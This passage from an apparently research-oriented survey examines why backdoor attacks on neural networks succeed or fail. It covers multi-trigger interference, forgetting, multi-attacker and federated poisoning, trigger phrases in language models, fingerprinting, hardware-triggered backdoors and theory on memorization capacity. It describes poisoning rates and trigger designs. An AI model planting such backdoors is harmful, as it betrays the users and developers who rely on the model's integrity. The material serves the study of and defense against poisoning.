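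These two figures look like the result of confusion between the triggers. If a network detects that one of the two is present but can't tell which, it gives each picture one target or the other, and the two success rates add up to about 100%. Here the sum is 93.4%, and it ranges from 90.7% to 95.8% across the four networks. On the 20-class ImageNet set, where Adv wasn't among the triggers, the patch reached 83.9% on ResNet-50 and 99.0% on ViT-Base with random targets.

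A larger network didn't resolve the confusion. The patch's success rate rose from 43.01% on ResNet-18 to 54.84% on ViT-Base, while Adv's fell from 47.73% to 37.50%. Each rate seems to be based on only about 90 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. But both networks learned most of the other triggers almost perfectly, so a general lack of capacity is unlikely to explain these two failures.

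Li and colleagues also stacked four triggers on the same picture: the patch, Dynamic, the photo filter and the warp. Before the twentieth pass through the data, the photo filter alone activated this combined backdoor 96.70% of the time, and the warp alone 45.81%. By the end of training, these rates had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%. The network probably learned to rely on other parts of the combination, so a component can become less effective even when no other backdoor competes with it.

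### Training on a new trigger can erase an old one

In the sequential experiments, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on one trigger for ten passes through the data and then moved to the next. The one-pixel trigger's attack success rate started at 91.85%, fell to 40.95% after the network trained on the BadNets patch, and fell to 2.48% after it trained on the Trojan trigger. Almost every other trigger also weakened as the network trained on later ones, an effect Li and colleagues call overwriting.

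When trained on all ten triggers together, the same kind of network kept the one-pixel trigger at 94.53%. This kind of network therefore has room for all ten backdoors, but sequential training moved away from the weights that support them all.

The training loss suggests why. Leaving out the weights on each term, parallel training and stage j of sequential training minimise

$$L_{\text{parallel}}=L_{\text{main}}+\sum_{k=1}^{10}L_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{stage }j}=L_{\text{main}}+L_j$$

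where L_k is the error on pictures with trigger k. Once training moves on from the one-pixel trigger, nothing in the loss penalises the network for ignoring it. Updates that help with the new trigger can damage the old response at no cost. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with plenty of spare capacity. Mixing some of the old examples into later training usually reduces it.

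This account assumes that later stages don't train on the earlier poisoned data. The paper's formal definition keeps that data in the dataset, so the last stage would train on all ten triggers, much as parallel poisoning does. But the one-pixel trigger's collapse suggests that the experiments left the earlier data out.

The BadNets patch is another reason to doubt that the network had run out of capacity. Its success rate had fallen to 45% by the time Li and colleagues introduced Dynamic, and training on Dynamic brought it back to 100%. If the network had been full, adding another backdoor should have weakened the patch further. Li and colleagues suggest that traces of an old trigger remain in the weights and that training on a similar pattern can revive them.

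Training a model on a new trigger doesn't always erase earlier ones. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a LLaMA2 model with seven billion weights that learned three secret prompts one after another. All three still produced their assigned responses after the last round of training.

### Experiments in which rival attackers fail

Some experiments do show triggers suppressing each other. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, gave each attacker a different pattern of randomly coloured pixels and trained ResNet-18 on the attackers' pooled data. On CIFAR-10, every attacker chose "bird" as the target. The ASR of the attacker who was there from the start fell as others joined:

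| Number of attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker's ASR (%) | 85.0 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

The attackers split a fixed 60% of the data, so each of the five had a fifth as many poisoned images as a lone attacker. This makes the comparison unfair, but it may not explain the whole drop. If the 60% was taken from all of CIFAR-10, each of the five still had roughly 1,000 poisoned images, about twice as many as each trigger had in Li and colleagues' successful runs.

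In Datta and colleagues' test with five attackers, one setting controlled both the share of poisoned images and the size and density of the pixel pattern. When the first attacker raised this setting from 0.2 to 0.4, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, while the rates of three others fell from at least 15% to 2.5% or less, which looks like direct competition. When all five raised it to 0.9, no success rate exceeded 8.3%. In both cases the triggers changed along with the amount of poison, so the results can't be attributed to the amount of poison alone.

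It is unclear why five triggers with the same target failed here, when ten coexisted in the same kind of network in Li and colleagues' experiments. Even if the network confused one trigger with another, it should still output "bird", because all five triggers have that target.

A follow-up study, Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, went up to 100 attackers. Mean ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.8% with one attacker to 12.1% with 100, and the results on three other ten-class datasets were similar. If the defender supplies a share V of the data and each of N attackers poisons a share p of their own part, each attacker's poisoning rate is

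$$\rho=\frac{(1-V)\,p}{N}$$

With V at 0.1 and p at 0.55, values used in some of the tests, a lone attacker poisons 49.5% of all the data, while each of 100 attackers poisons 0.495%. The number of poisoned images per trigger falls a hundredfold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of crowding from the effect of having too few examples.

The triggers still affected the model. With 100 attackers, it labelled 84.6% of the defender's validation pictures correctly but gave only 15.5% of triggered pictures their true label. A model that ignored the triggers should have labelled many more of the triggered pictures correctly. The random pixels may have hidden the objects, or the model may have detected a trigger and output another attacker's target label.

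Datta and Shadbolt argue that a model of fixed capacity can hold only a limited number of subnetworks, each of which handles one trigger. Some limit must exist, but 100 triggers probably don't reach it in a network like ResNet-18, which has learned 1,000 separate patches on ImageNet.

### When attackers' updates cancel out

Federated learning provides a clearer case of interference without a shortage of capacity. Many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages their updates. *Act in Collusion* (2024) tested several malicious participants who used white blocks in different corners of the picture as triggers, each with a different target. The shared model couldn't keep all the backdoors, and the cosine similarity between the attackers' updates was negative in every case. The updates therefore pointed in partly opposite directions, so averaging them cancelled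 some of each attacker's progress.

*Infighting in the Dark* (2024) reports the same kind of conflict whether attackers use the same method or different ones. In *SPA* (2025), three attackers with different targets interfered with each other under ordinary training. Optimising the triggers reduced the interference, as did making each triggered picture's internal features resemble those of its target class. These changes made the triggers easier to learn together, so the attackers didn't need a larger network.

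The problem also arises in vertical federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same examples. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) finds that triggers can still interfere when each is designed for its own target class, and that current attacks cannot balance their strength across classes.

### The matched comparison, in language models

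*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison missing from the low-rate image experiments, but for language models. The researchers inserted each of three trigger phrases, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", into 150 training examples with false labels, drawn from sentiment and toxicity tasks. They then fine-tuned models on each phrase alone and on all three together, so each trigger had 150 examples either way.

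| Model | "James Bond", alone / together (ASR, %) | "Martin King", alone / together (ASR, %) | "Paris France", alone / together (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 89.45 / 88.21 | 90.11 / 90.23 | 91.67 / 91.47 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 98.55 / 98.82 | 95.88 / 96.54 | 94.44 / 94.92 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 89.05 / 89.12 | 90.88 / 92.33 | 91.18 / 90.72 |

No trigger's success rate changed by more than 1.5 points, and six of the nine rates were slightly higher when the triggers shared a model. The phrase "Tom Jerry", which the models had never seen as a trigger, produced the target label about 20% of the time through ordinary mistakes. The experiment rules out noticeable crowding, but only among three triggers and on tasks with two possible answers.

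Sivapiromrat and colleagues also found that similar phrases reinforce each other. When they trained Llama only on "James Bond", the word "James" alone worked 42.73% of the time. Adding two phrases that the model represents in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar", raised this to 70.90%. Adding two less similar phrases raised it only to 43.00%. As with image triggers that share a target, the model seems to have learned a pattern common to the similar phrases.

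Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, tested behaviours that differ more from one another. They trained language models to refuse harmful requests, adopt a style, identify themselves or give restricted answers when the system prompt contained the matching marker. For each behaviour, they used 200 examples with the marker and 200 without.

All four behaviours worked together with little interference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the marker for restricted answers became much less reliable when the model also had to learn the other three. *Backdoor4Good* attributes this to competition for shared internal resources. But that marker was already Gemma's least reliable when learned alone, with a success rate of 82%. Gemma was also the largest of the three models, so the number of weights doesn't explain the pattern. The way a particular model represents the behaviours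 may matter more.

### Tens of thousands of secret prompts in one model

Owners of language models sometimes add fingerprints, each a secret trigger prompt paired with a set response, so that they can recognise unauthorised copies. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its general benchmark scores. Each prompt was 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and each response was a single token.

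Much of the difference came from how the responses were chosen. With ordinary English prompts and random responses, the model's scores fell sharply beyond 256 fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues instead ranked responses by their probability under the original model, skipped the top ones that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three. These responses are unusual but plausible, so the model needs only a small adjustment to learn them. The drop beyond 256 therefore reflected how much each prompt-response pair disrupted the model rather than a limit on how many pairs it could store.

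Nasery and colleagues also pulled the weights back towards the original model during training and mixed in ordinary text. With 1,024 fingerprints, these measures raised the average benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1, but the share of fingerprints that survived later fine-tuning on other data fell from 97.1% to 77%. This trade-off between general ability and fingerprint survival depended on how they trained the model, not on its size.

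The share of fingerprints that survived also fell as they added more, though the total number that survived kept rising. With 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% remained. They explain that the model gave each response a lower probability when it had more fingerprints to learn, which left more of them close to being forgotten. This is a mild form of crowding, caused partly by the limits on how far the weights could move. The one-billion-weight model still kept close to half of its 8,192 fingerprints, and with 1,024 fingerprints each, the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8-billion-weight model.

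A fingerprint is less demanding than an image trigger because it only has to work for one exact prompt, while a patch has to work on pictures the model has never seen. Llama also had more weights per trigger. Its eight billion weights held 24,576 fingerprints, which leaves about 330,000 weights for each, while the ResNet-18 that learned 1,000 patches had about 12,000 per patch. The fingerprint count is therefore unlikely to be near Llama's limit.

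### An attack that struggles with five pictures

A much smaller number of backdoors can make an attack fail if the planting method is easily disrupted. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers give different labels to the same picture on different graphics processors. The trigger is the hardware, so the attacker adds nothing to the picture. Processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences. The attacker moves the model's decision boundary very close to a chosen picture, then reorders or slightly changes the weights until the rounding differences flip the label on one processor but not the other.

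With one target picture, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on nearly every pair of processors. Success fell as the number of pictures rose from two to five, staying above 50% for up to four pictures, and larger sets made the attack ineffective. Möller and colleagues reason that the attack's objectives conflict when it must place several unrelated pictures near their decision boundaries while preserving accuracy.

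The drop could have causes other than a lack of capacity in the networks. The attack tried 256 modified models in each of at most six rounds, however many pictures it had to handle. If success requires every picture to flip, some decline would also occur without any conflict between them. For example, if each picture flipped independently 90% of the time, all five would flip in only 59% of attempts. A longer search on the same networks would help show whether suitable weights exist for five pictures.

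## What does learning theory say about spare capacity?

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines precisely the sense in which a backdoor needs spare capacity. The model must be able to label triggered inputs as the attacker wants while still getting the main task right. Whether it can depends on where the clean data lie and which triggers the attacker can use, so neither the number of weights nor the number of classes determines it. The theorems cover only two classes, and they concern which classifiers exist, not which ones training finds.

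### The regions left over

Manoj and Blum start with a set of possible inputs and a distribution D of clean inputs, each labelled +1 or −1. The learner picks a classifier from a fixed collection H, the hypothesis class. For a neural network, H would contain every function the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. One member of H, h\*, labels all clean inputs correctly.

A patch function adds a trigger to an input without changing its true label. Putting a sticker on a stop sign is an example, but repainting it as a speed limit sign isn't, because that changes the true label. The attacker chooses a target label, a patch function from an allowed set, and a number m. They then take m random clean inputs with the other label, apply the patch function, and add the results to the training set as dirty-label examples, marked with the target label. The learner returns the classifier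 in H that makes the fewest training errors.

The attack succeeds if two conditions hold. First, some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together without error. Second, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's classifier gives the target label to at least a fraction 1−ε of new triggered inputs, however many clean examples there are.

Memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty regions X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies

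$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\bigr]=1$$

The classifier can give the regions any combination of labels and still make no mistakes on clean data. For backdoors, a region counts only if an allowed trigger can produce it. Each such region consists of the triggered versions of all clean inputs with the non-target label.

If this capacity is zero, no attack can succeed. If it is at least one, some allowed trigger works, given enough poisoned examples. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once and choose a target label for each.

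If the capacity is zero, a classifier can't force the target label on triggered inputs without making errors on clean data. If triggered inputs also occur in clean data, forcing the target label on them causes clean errors. If they don't, a classifier that forces the target label shows that the region they occupy can take either label, since h\* already gives it the other one, so the capacity would be at least one.

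### An upper limit from VC dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side can produce all eight labellings of the three corners of a triangle. No set of four points can be labelled in every way. At the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of these classifiers is therefore three. For linear classifiers with d features, it is d+1, or d if the boundary has to pass through the origin.

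The memorization capacity of a hypothesis class H can't exceed its VC dimension, because if H can label k regions in every combination, then one point from each region gives k points that H can label in every way. Memorization capacity is the part of H's total flexibility, as measured by the VC dimension, that remains once the main task is fixed. The two can be equal when the main task constrains H very little, as in an example where all the clean data sit at a single point.

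### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose each input has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and clean inputs always have x₃ = 0. The clean data then fill part of a plane, using s = 2 of the d = 3 dimensions. The true label is the sign of x₁, and x₁ is between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1. One trigger raises x₃ by 1 and another lowers it by 1. A linear classifier returns the sign of x₁ + 4x₃.

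| Clean input | True label | Score without a trigger | Score with x₃ raised | Score with x₃ lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | +1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | −1 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

The weight on x₃ has no effect on clean inputs. The raising trigger forces the label +1 when this weight is 4 and −1 when it is −4. The attacker can force either label, so the memorization capacity is at least one.

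However, the two triggers can't both force +1. Suppose the classifier correctly gives a clean input the label −1, with score a, and the weight on x₃ is w. The triggered scores are a + w and a − w. Their average is a, which is negative, so at least one of them is negative. More poison or better training wouldn't help, because no linear classifier has the capacity to make both triggers work. A small network with a hidden layer does, since it can compute |x₃|, and x₁ + 4|x₃| is positive with either trigger.

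The number of triggers can still exceed the memorization capacity. With a weight of 4, raising x₃ by 1, 2 or 5 forces the label +1, and lowering it still forces −1. All these triggers use one spare dimension. A capacity of k guarantees that k triggers can be given any combination of labels, but an attacker needs only one combination.

Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger can add any pattern, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s, where d is the number of input features and s is the number of dimensions that clean inputs fill. With 1,000 features, the capacity is at least 900 if clean inputs fill 100 dimensions, and at least 50 if they fill 950. A main task can therefore crowd out backdoors if its inputs fill enough dimensions, but photographs of ten classes may fill as many as photographs of 200. The corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' MNIST attack was exactly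 a spare dimension, because it was dark in every normal image.

The attacker may not need to know which directions are spare, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) shows that a random trigger works when the number of dimensions, d, is at least of the order of (s + ln(1/δ))/γ², where γ is the gap between the clean inputs and the boundary. For s = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, that is about 10,500 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 92,000 under the 2021 version of the theorem.

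Faint triggers need large weights. In the example, a trigger that raised x₃ by only 0.1 would need a weight of about 40. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that must give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. A trigger must then move the score from −1 or below to +1 or above. If the learner also limits the length of its weight vector to 1/γ, the trigger must have a length of at least 2γ. Weak triggers and limited capacity therefore partly overlap as explanations, because a trigger that is too faint for a class with small weights may work for a class with large ones.

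### When the data leave no room

Now suppose the clean inputs fill a solid ball, no inputs can lie outside it, and the boundary still passes through the centre. Tilting the boundary even slightly mislabels the clean inputs in a thin wedge on each side. A linear classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs must therefore agree with h\* everywhere inside the ball. Manoj and Blum prove that the memorization capacity is zero for any such convex shape, so no trigger can work.

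Adding dimensions doesn't add memorization capacity if the data fill the new dimensions too. When the data fill a 3,000-dimensional ball, these classifiers have a VC dimension of 3,000 but a memorization capacity of zero. A more flexible hypothesis class can therefore have just as little room for a backdoor.

Some hypothesis classes have spare capacity even when clean inputs occur everywhere. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the classifier can switch between labels at most ten times along that interval. Memorising an extra point takes two switches, one to change the label and one to change it back. A main task that needs two switches leaves room for at least four extra points, while one that needs eight leaves room for at least one. This example is the closest match to the popular idea that a complicated main task uses up the model's capacity. However, the memorised regions here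 are single points, whereas a real trigger has to work on many different pictures.

### Why the number of clean examples drops out

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is, up to a constant,

$$m\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of clean examples. A classifier that fails on more than a share ε of triggered inputs would probably get at least one of the m poisoned examples wrong, so the learner would reject it for one that fits all the training data. Adding clean examples can rule out more classifiers, but it can't make the learner accept one that gets a poisoned example wrong.

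With a VC dimension of 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 292 poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is then 2.8% with 10,000 clean examples and 0.003% with ten million. The attack has the same guarantee in both cases, which is a good reason to report the number of poisoned images.

With k triggers, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ), and each trigger needs its own examples. For 200 triggers, the requirement rises only from 292 to about 398 examples per trigger, but the total is about 80,000. An attacker who adds triggers while keeping the total fixed will eventually have too few examples per trigger for the guarantee to apply, even if the class has ample memorization capacity.

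The formula gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and for neural networks this bound is very loose. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights and a VC dimension probably also in the millions, but Schneider and colleagues' network learned 1,000 patches from eight images per patch.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong. Their linear learner balances training errors against the size of its weights. Suppose the example has length r in a direction that clean data never use, and let a be the learned weight in that direction. The learner then chooses a to minimise

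$$\tfrac12a^2+C\max(0,\,1-ar)$$

where C sets how much errors matter. With C = 0.25, an example of length 2 gets a score of 1, but an example of length 1 gets only 0.25. At test time, the attacker adds a copy of the pattern that is large enough to outweigh the picture's ordinary score. The model's answers on clean inputs are exactly those of a model without the backdoor, because a multiplies zero there.

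If clean data do vary in that direction, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples, because the single poisoned example has to outweigh their combined effect. The amount of clean data can therefore matter when the learner accepts some errors to keep its weights small. In tests on real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with much weaker poisoned examples than the guarantee requires.

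### When a poisoned model does well on both kinds of input

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024; not the teams behind DSA and the all-to-X attacks) study how accurate a poisoned model will be on clean and triggered inputs. They again assume two classes and a trigger that adds the same pattern to every input.

Let R be the model's average error over the poisoned data distribution, measured against the best possible predictor for it, and let ρ be the poisoning rate. For triggers that are long enough, they prove that

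$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{R}{1-\rho}+c\left(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad r_{\text{triggered}}\le\frac{R}{\rho}+c\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constants c and α depend on how one measures error. The quantity h measures overlap as the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, in the trigger's direction.

At a 1% poisoning rate, an R of 0.001 adds only about 0.001 to the limit on clean error but 0.1 to the limit on triggered error, because a model can do badly on 1% of its data and still have a low average error. This holds for any number of classes. If 200 triggers share that 1%, each has a weight of 0.005%. Dividing R by that weight multiplies it by 20,000, so a low overall training error gives almost no guarantee that any particular trigger works.

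The overlap shrinks when the trigger is longer or points in a direction where clean data vary little. If clean data follow a Gaussian distribution in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to ImageNet's 1.28 million would require a trigger only about 14% longer, if nothing else changed. If clean data have an unused direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds, which agrees with the linear example.

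"Succeeds" here means only that both errors shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error as the dataset grows, with ρ held fixed. Peinemann and colleagues object that the errors could still differ by a very large constant factor.

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet models on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch at a 5% poisoning rate and varied the patch's pixel value. Raising it from 1 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased backdoor accuracy from 51% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. The weaker trigger hurt both tasks even though the poisoning rate, patch size and type of network stayed the same, so lower accuracy on both tasks is not necessarily a sign of competition over capacity. The measure of trigger strength is a little odd, because they describe the patch as replacing the original pixels, and a value of 1 would make it almost black.

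These bounds can't test the capacity explanation directly. For the results about growing datasets, Wang and colleagues assume that the model learns the poisoned data about as fast as it would learn clean data. This assumption rules out a shortage of capacity. The remaining reasons a backdoor can fail are that the poisoning rate is too low, the trigger is too short, or the trigger looks too much like clean data.

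### Existing is not the same as learnable

Manoj and Blum assume that some classifier in H performs the main task perfectly and that the learner finds a classifier with the fewest training errors. Neither assumption fits Tiny-ImageNet well, because small networks make many mistakes on it and training may stop before the model has fitted every poisoned image. Manoj and Blum also caution that VC dimension doesn't explain how neural networks generalise to new inputs. The theorems don't cover gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains these networks, so even when a positive memorization capacity guarantees that suitable weights exist, training could fail to find them.

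Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that planting a backdoor through the labels of poisoned data amounts to learning the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. In the extreme case where no efficient procedure can learn that rule, no efficient poisoning attack can plant the backdoor, even in a network large enough to represent the rule.

He fine-tuned four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512.

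With 10,000 triggered examples, the models told new triggers apart from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule. Under the hard rule, they scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on but only 50% to 51% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. They had room to memorise most of the examples but didn't learn the rule. This result shows that an attack can score at chance in a very large model, but it doesn't explain why patches fail on Tiny-ImageNet, because a fixed image patch is a far simpler rule.

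### More than two classes

No published work seems to extend memorization capacity to many classes. Manoj still uses two labels in the 2025 restatement. Other theoretical papers address different questions. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) bounds a model's clean error in terms of its error on a clean-label poisoned training set. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses VC dimension to determine when a defender with unlimited computing power can recognise a triggered input.

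Linear classifiers give some idea of what an extension might contain. A linear classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Each class has its own weight on a spare dimension, and none of these weights affects clean inputs. An attacker who wants triggered pictures classified as "hen" needs only a large enough weight for "hen" on that dimension, whether there are ten classes or 200. With 200 spare dimensions, 200 triggers can each have their own target.

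In principle, two spare dimensions would also be enough. If the 200 triggers are equally spaced around a circle and each class's weights point at its own trigger, the right class always gains the most, but only 0.05% more than its neighbours. The weights therefore have to be about 2,000 times as large as they would be if each trigger had its own dimension. The difficulty comes from the similarity between triggers and grows gradually as they get closer together.

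A linear classifier cannot learn an all-to-all attack, however many spare dimensions it has. Adding a fixed pattern changes each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever the picture shows. To turn a correctly classified cat into a dog, the trigger must raise the dog score more than it raises the cat score. To turn dogs into birds, it must raise the bird score more than the dog score, and to turn birds into cats, it must raise the cat score more than the bird score. No three numbers can satisfy all of these conditions. A network with hidden layers can respond to the trigger differently depending on what the picture shows, which is how ResNet-18 could learn such an attack on Tiny-ImageNet.

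## Are smaller models harder to backdoor?

Smaller models are sometimes harder to backdoor, usually because they need more poisoned examples or a stronger trigger. In one comparison, the attack success rate was 30 percentage points higher on a larger image classifier than on a smaller one, but tripling the amount of poisoned data closed most of the gap. Other experiments found no effect of size, or found that the larger model was harder to backdoor. Very few of these experiments changed size alone, because larger networks also tend to have a different architecture, better pretraining and higher clean accuracy.

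### An attack on energy use

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give the clearest statement of the capacity explanation, although their backdoor doesn't change any labels. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many values inside a network are zero because ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative value with zero. The backdoor makes more values nonzero when a picture contains the trigger, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

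The network must label both clean and triggered pictures correctly while using little energy on clean pictures and more on triggered ones. The attacker, who controls training, first adds an extra class for triggered pictures, which teaches the network to tell them apart from clean ones. The attacker then removes that class and fine-tunes the network to give triggered pictures their true labels.

In the table, the energy ratio is the energy used by a chip that skips zeros, as a percentage of the energy used by one that doesn't.

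| Network and dataset | Accuracy without backdoor (%) | Backdoored, clean pictures (%) | Backdoored, triggered pictures (%) | Energy ratio, clean / triggered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.49 | 94.36 | 92.64 | 86.29 / 87.30 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 72.90 | 68.02 | 66.14 | 87.81 / 89.00 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 94.35 | 93.15 | 91.97 | 81.99 / 83.13 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet | 72.66 | 69.39 | 60.66 | 82.31 / 83.23 |

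On CIFAR-10, the backdoor reduced accuracy only slightly. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures by 4.9 points, and the backdoored model's accuracy on triggered pictures was 6.8 points below the original model's accuracy on clean pictures. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute these losses to the diversity of the classes and to an objective too complex for the models' capacity. They think that relatively shallow models struggle to learn good features for classification and the backdoor at the same time, and that more parameters would help.

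They didn't train a larger network to check this, and the two networks they used give mixed evidence. MobileNet-V2 has about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18, yet it lost less accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures (3.3 points). But it did worse on triggered pictures, where its accuracy was 12 points below the original model's. The energy effect was also about as strong with 200 classes as with ten, since the trigger raised the energy ratio by 0.9 to 1.2 points in all four cases.

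Other differences could explain the lower accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. The learning rate was ten times as high as on CIFAR-10. The trigger, a brightness ramp blended over the whole picture, may also hide details that matter more when there are 200 classes. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues don't report how well a clean model classifies pictures with the ramp, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy on triggered pictures comes from the backdoor.

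They also point to the baseline accuracy of 73% as a sign that the models were struggling, but low test accuracy doesn't show that a network has run out of capacity. A network can fit almost all of its training pictures and still get a quarter of new ones wrong, especially with only 500 examples per class.

### Changing the width of a network

An earlier study, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), varied model size while testing backdoors in federated learning. The attacker collects natural but unusual examples, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, and labels them "truck" without adding any pattern to the pictures. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of these planes, so the honest participants have no correctly labelled examples to counteract the attack.

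In a comparison of a nine-layer VGG network with a half-width version and a wider one, the backdoor was easier to insert in the wider network and harder to insert in the half-width one. Halving the width of every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights.

They ran a similar test on an LSTM, an older kind of language network, that classified tweets as positive or negative. The backdoor made it label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. They gave the word vectors and hidden layers the same size and tried sizes of 25, 50, 100 and 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at 100 and 200 but harder at smaller sizes.

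These results support a link between size and vulnerability, but they don't show that the small networks lacked the capacity for the backdoor. In federated learning, updates from honest participants can erase a backdoor between the attacker's turns, so a small network may learn it more slowly or forget it faster. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also note that the smaller models did worse on the main task. A defender who chose a small model to keep backdoors out would therefore lose accuracy.

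They also prove a result that shows why width could help. Suppose the attacker changes the weights of only one layer in a fully connected network. The clean and backdoor examples each produce a list of values that enter that layer. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, the attacker can change the layer's output for the backdoor examples and leave it exactly the same for all the clean ones. When small changes to the pictures can already fool the original network, the required change in the weights is at most

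$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{s}$$

Here ε is the largest change to a picture needed to fool the network, m is the number of backdoor examples, and s measures how distinct the lists are, with s close to zero when some lists are nearly redundant.

The condition can hold only if each list contains at least as many values as there are examples. For CIFAR-10, that means more than 50,000 values. Meeting the condition guarantees a backdoor, but in practice a backdoor needs far fewer values. The guarantee also covers only the listed examples, while a useful trigger has to work on new pictures.

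*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a cleaner test of the effect of model size. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. The attacker adds manipulated images containing a trigger to the student's training data but leaves the teacher clean. The manipulation makes the teacher wrongly give these images the target label, and the student learns to associate that label with the trigger.

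The experiment used a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10 and eight students that differed only in the width of their last block, with between 3.01 million and 11.17 million parameters. Even in the smallest student, the attack success rate stayed high on test images that contained the trigger without the manipulation. Removing almost three-quarters of the parameters therefore didn't prevent the backdoor, though the test covered only ten classes.

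Network depth has no consistent effect on attack success rate (ASR) either. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports results for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with three undefended PreAct-ResNets. ASR was 88.93% with 18 layers, 87.69% with 34 and 92.32% with 50. Clean accuracy ranged only from 92.35% to 93.22%, so differences in clean accuracy can't have hidden a large effect of model size.

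### AlexNet resists backdoors despite its size

*SoK* (2023) concludes that large models are more vulnerable. Its experiments covered 11,120 backdoored models based on four pretrained networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the data. For patch attacks, the side of the patch was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width.

VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor, particularly on CIFAR-10 at the lowest poisoning rate. *SoK* attributes this to VGG-19 having the most neurons, which would let it encode more patterns from a small part of the dataset. AlexNet was the hardest to backdoor.

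The number of weights doesn't explain that ranking. In their standard ImageNet versions, AlexNet and ResNet-152 each have about 60 million weights, while GoogLeNet has only about seven million. If having fewer weights made a network harder to backdoor, GoogLeNet should have been the hardest.

The frozen layers are a more likely explanation. In the main set-up, training updated only the last layer and any batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. Under this restriction, AlexNet's ASR was close to 0%. AlexNet and VGG-19 have last layers of the same size, but AlexNet has no batch-normalisation layers, so training could not adapt any of its earlier layers to the trigger. In the other three networks, training could make at least small adjustments to the earlier layers.

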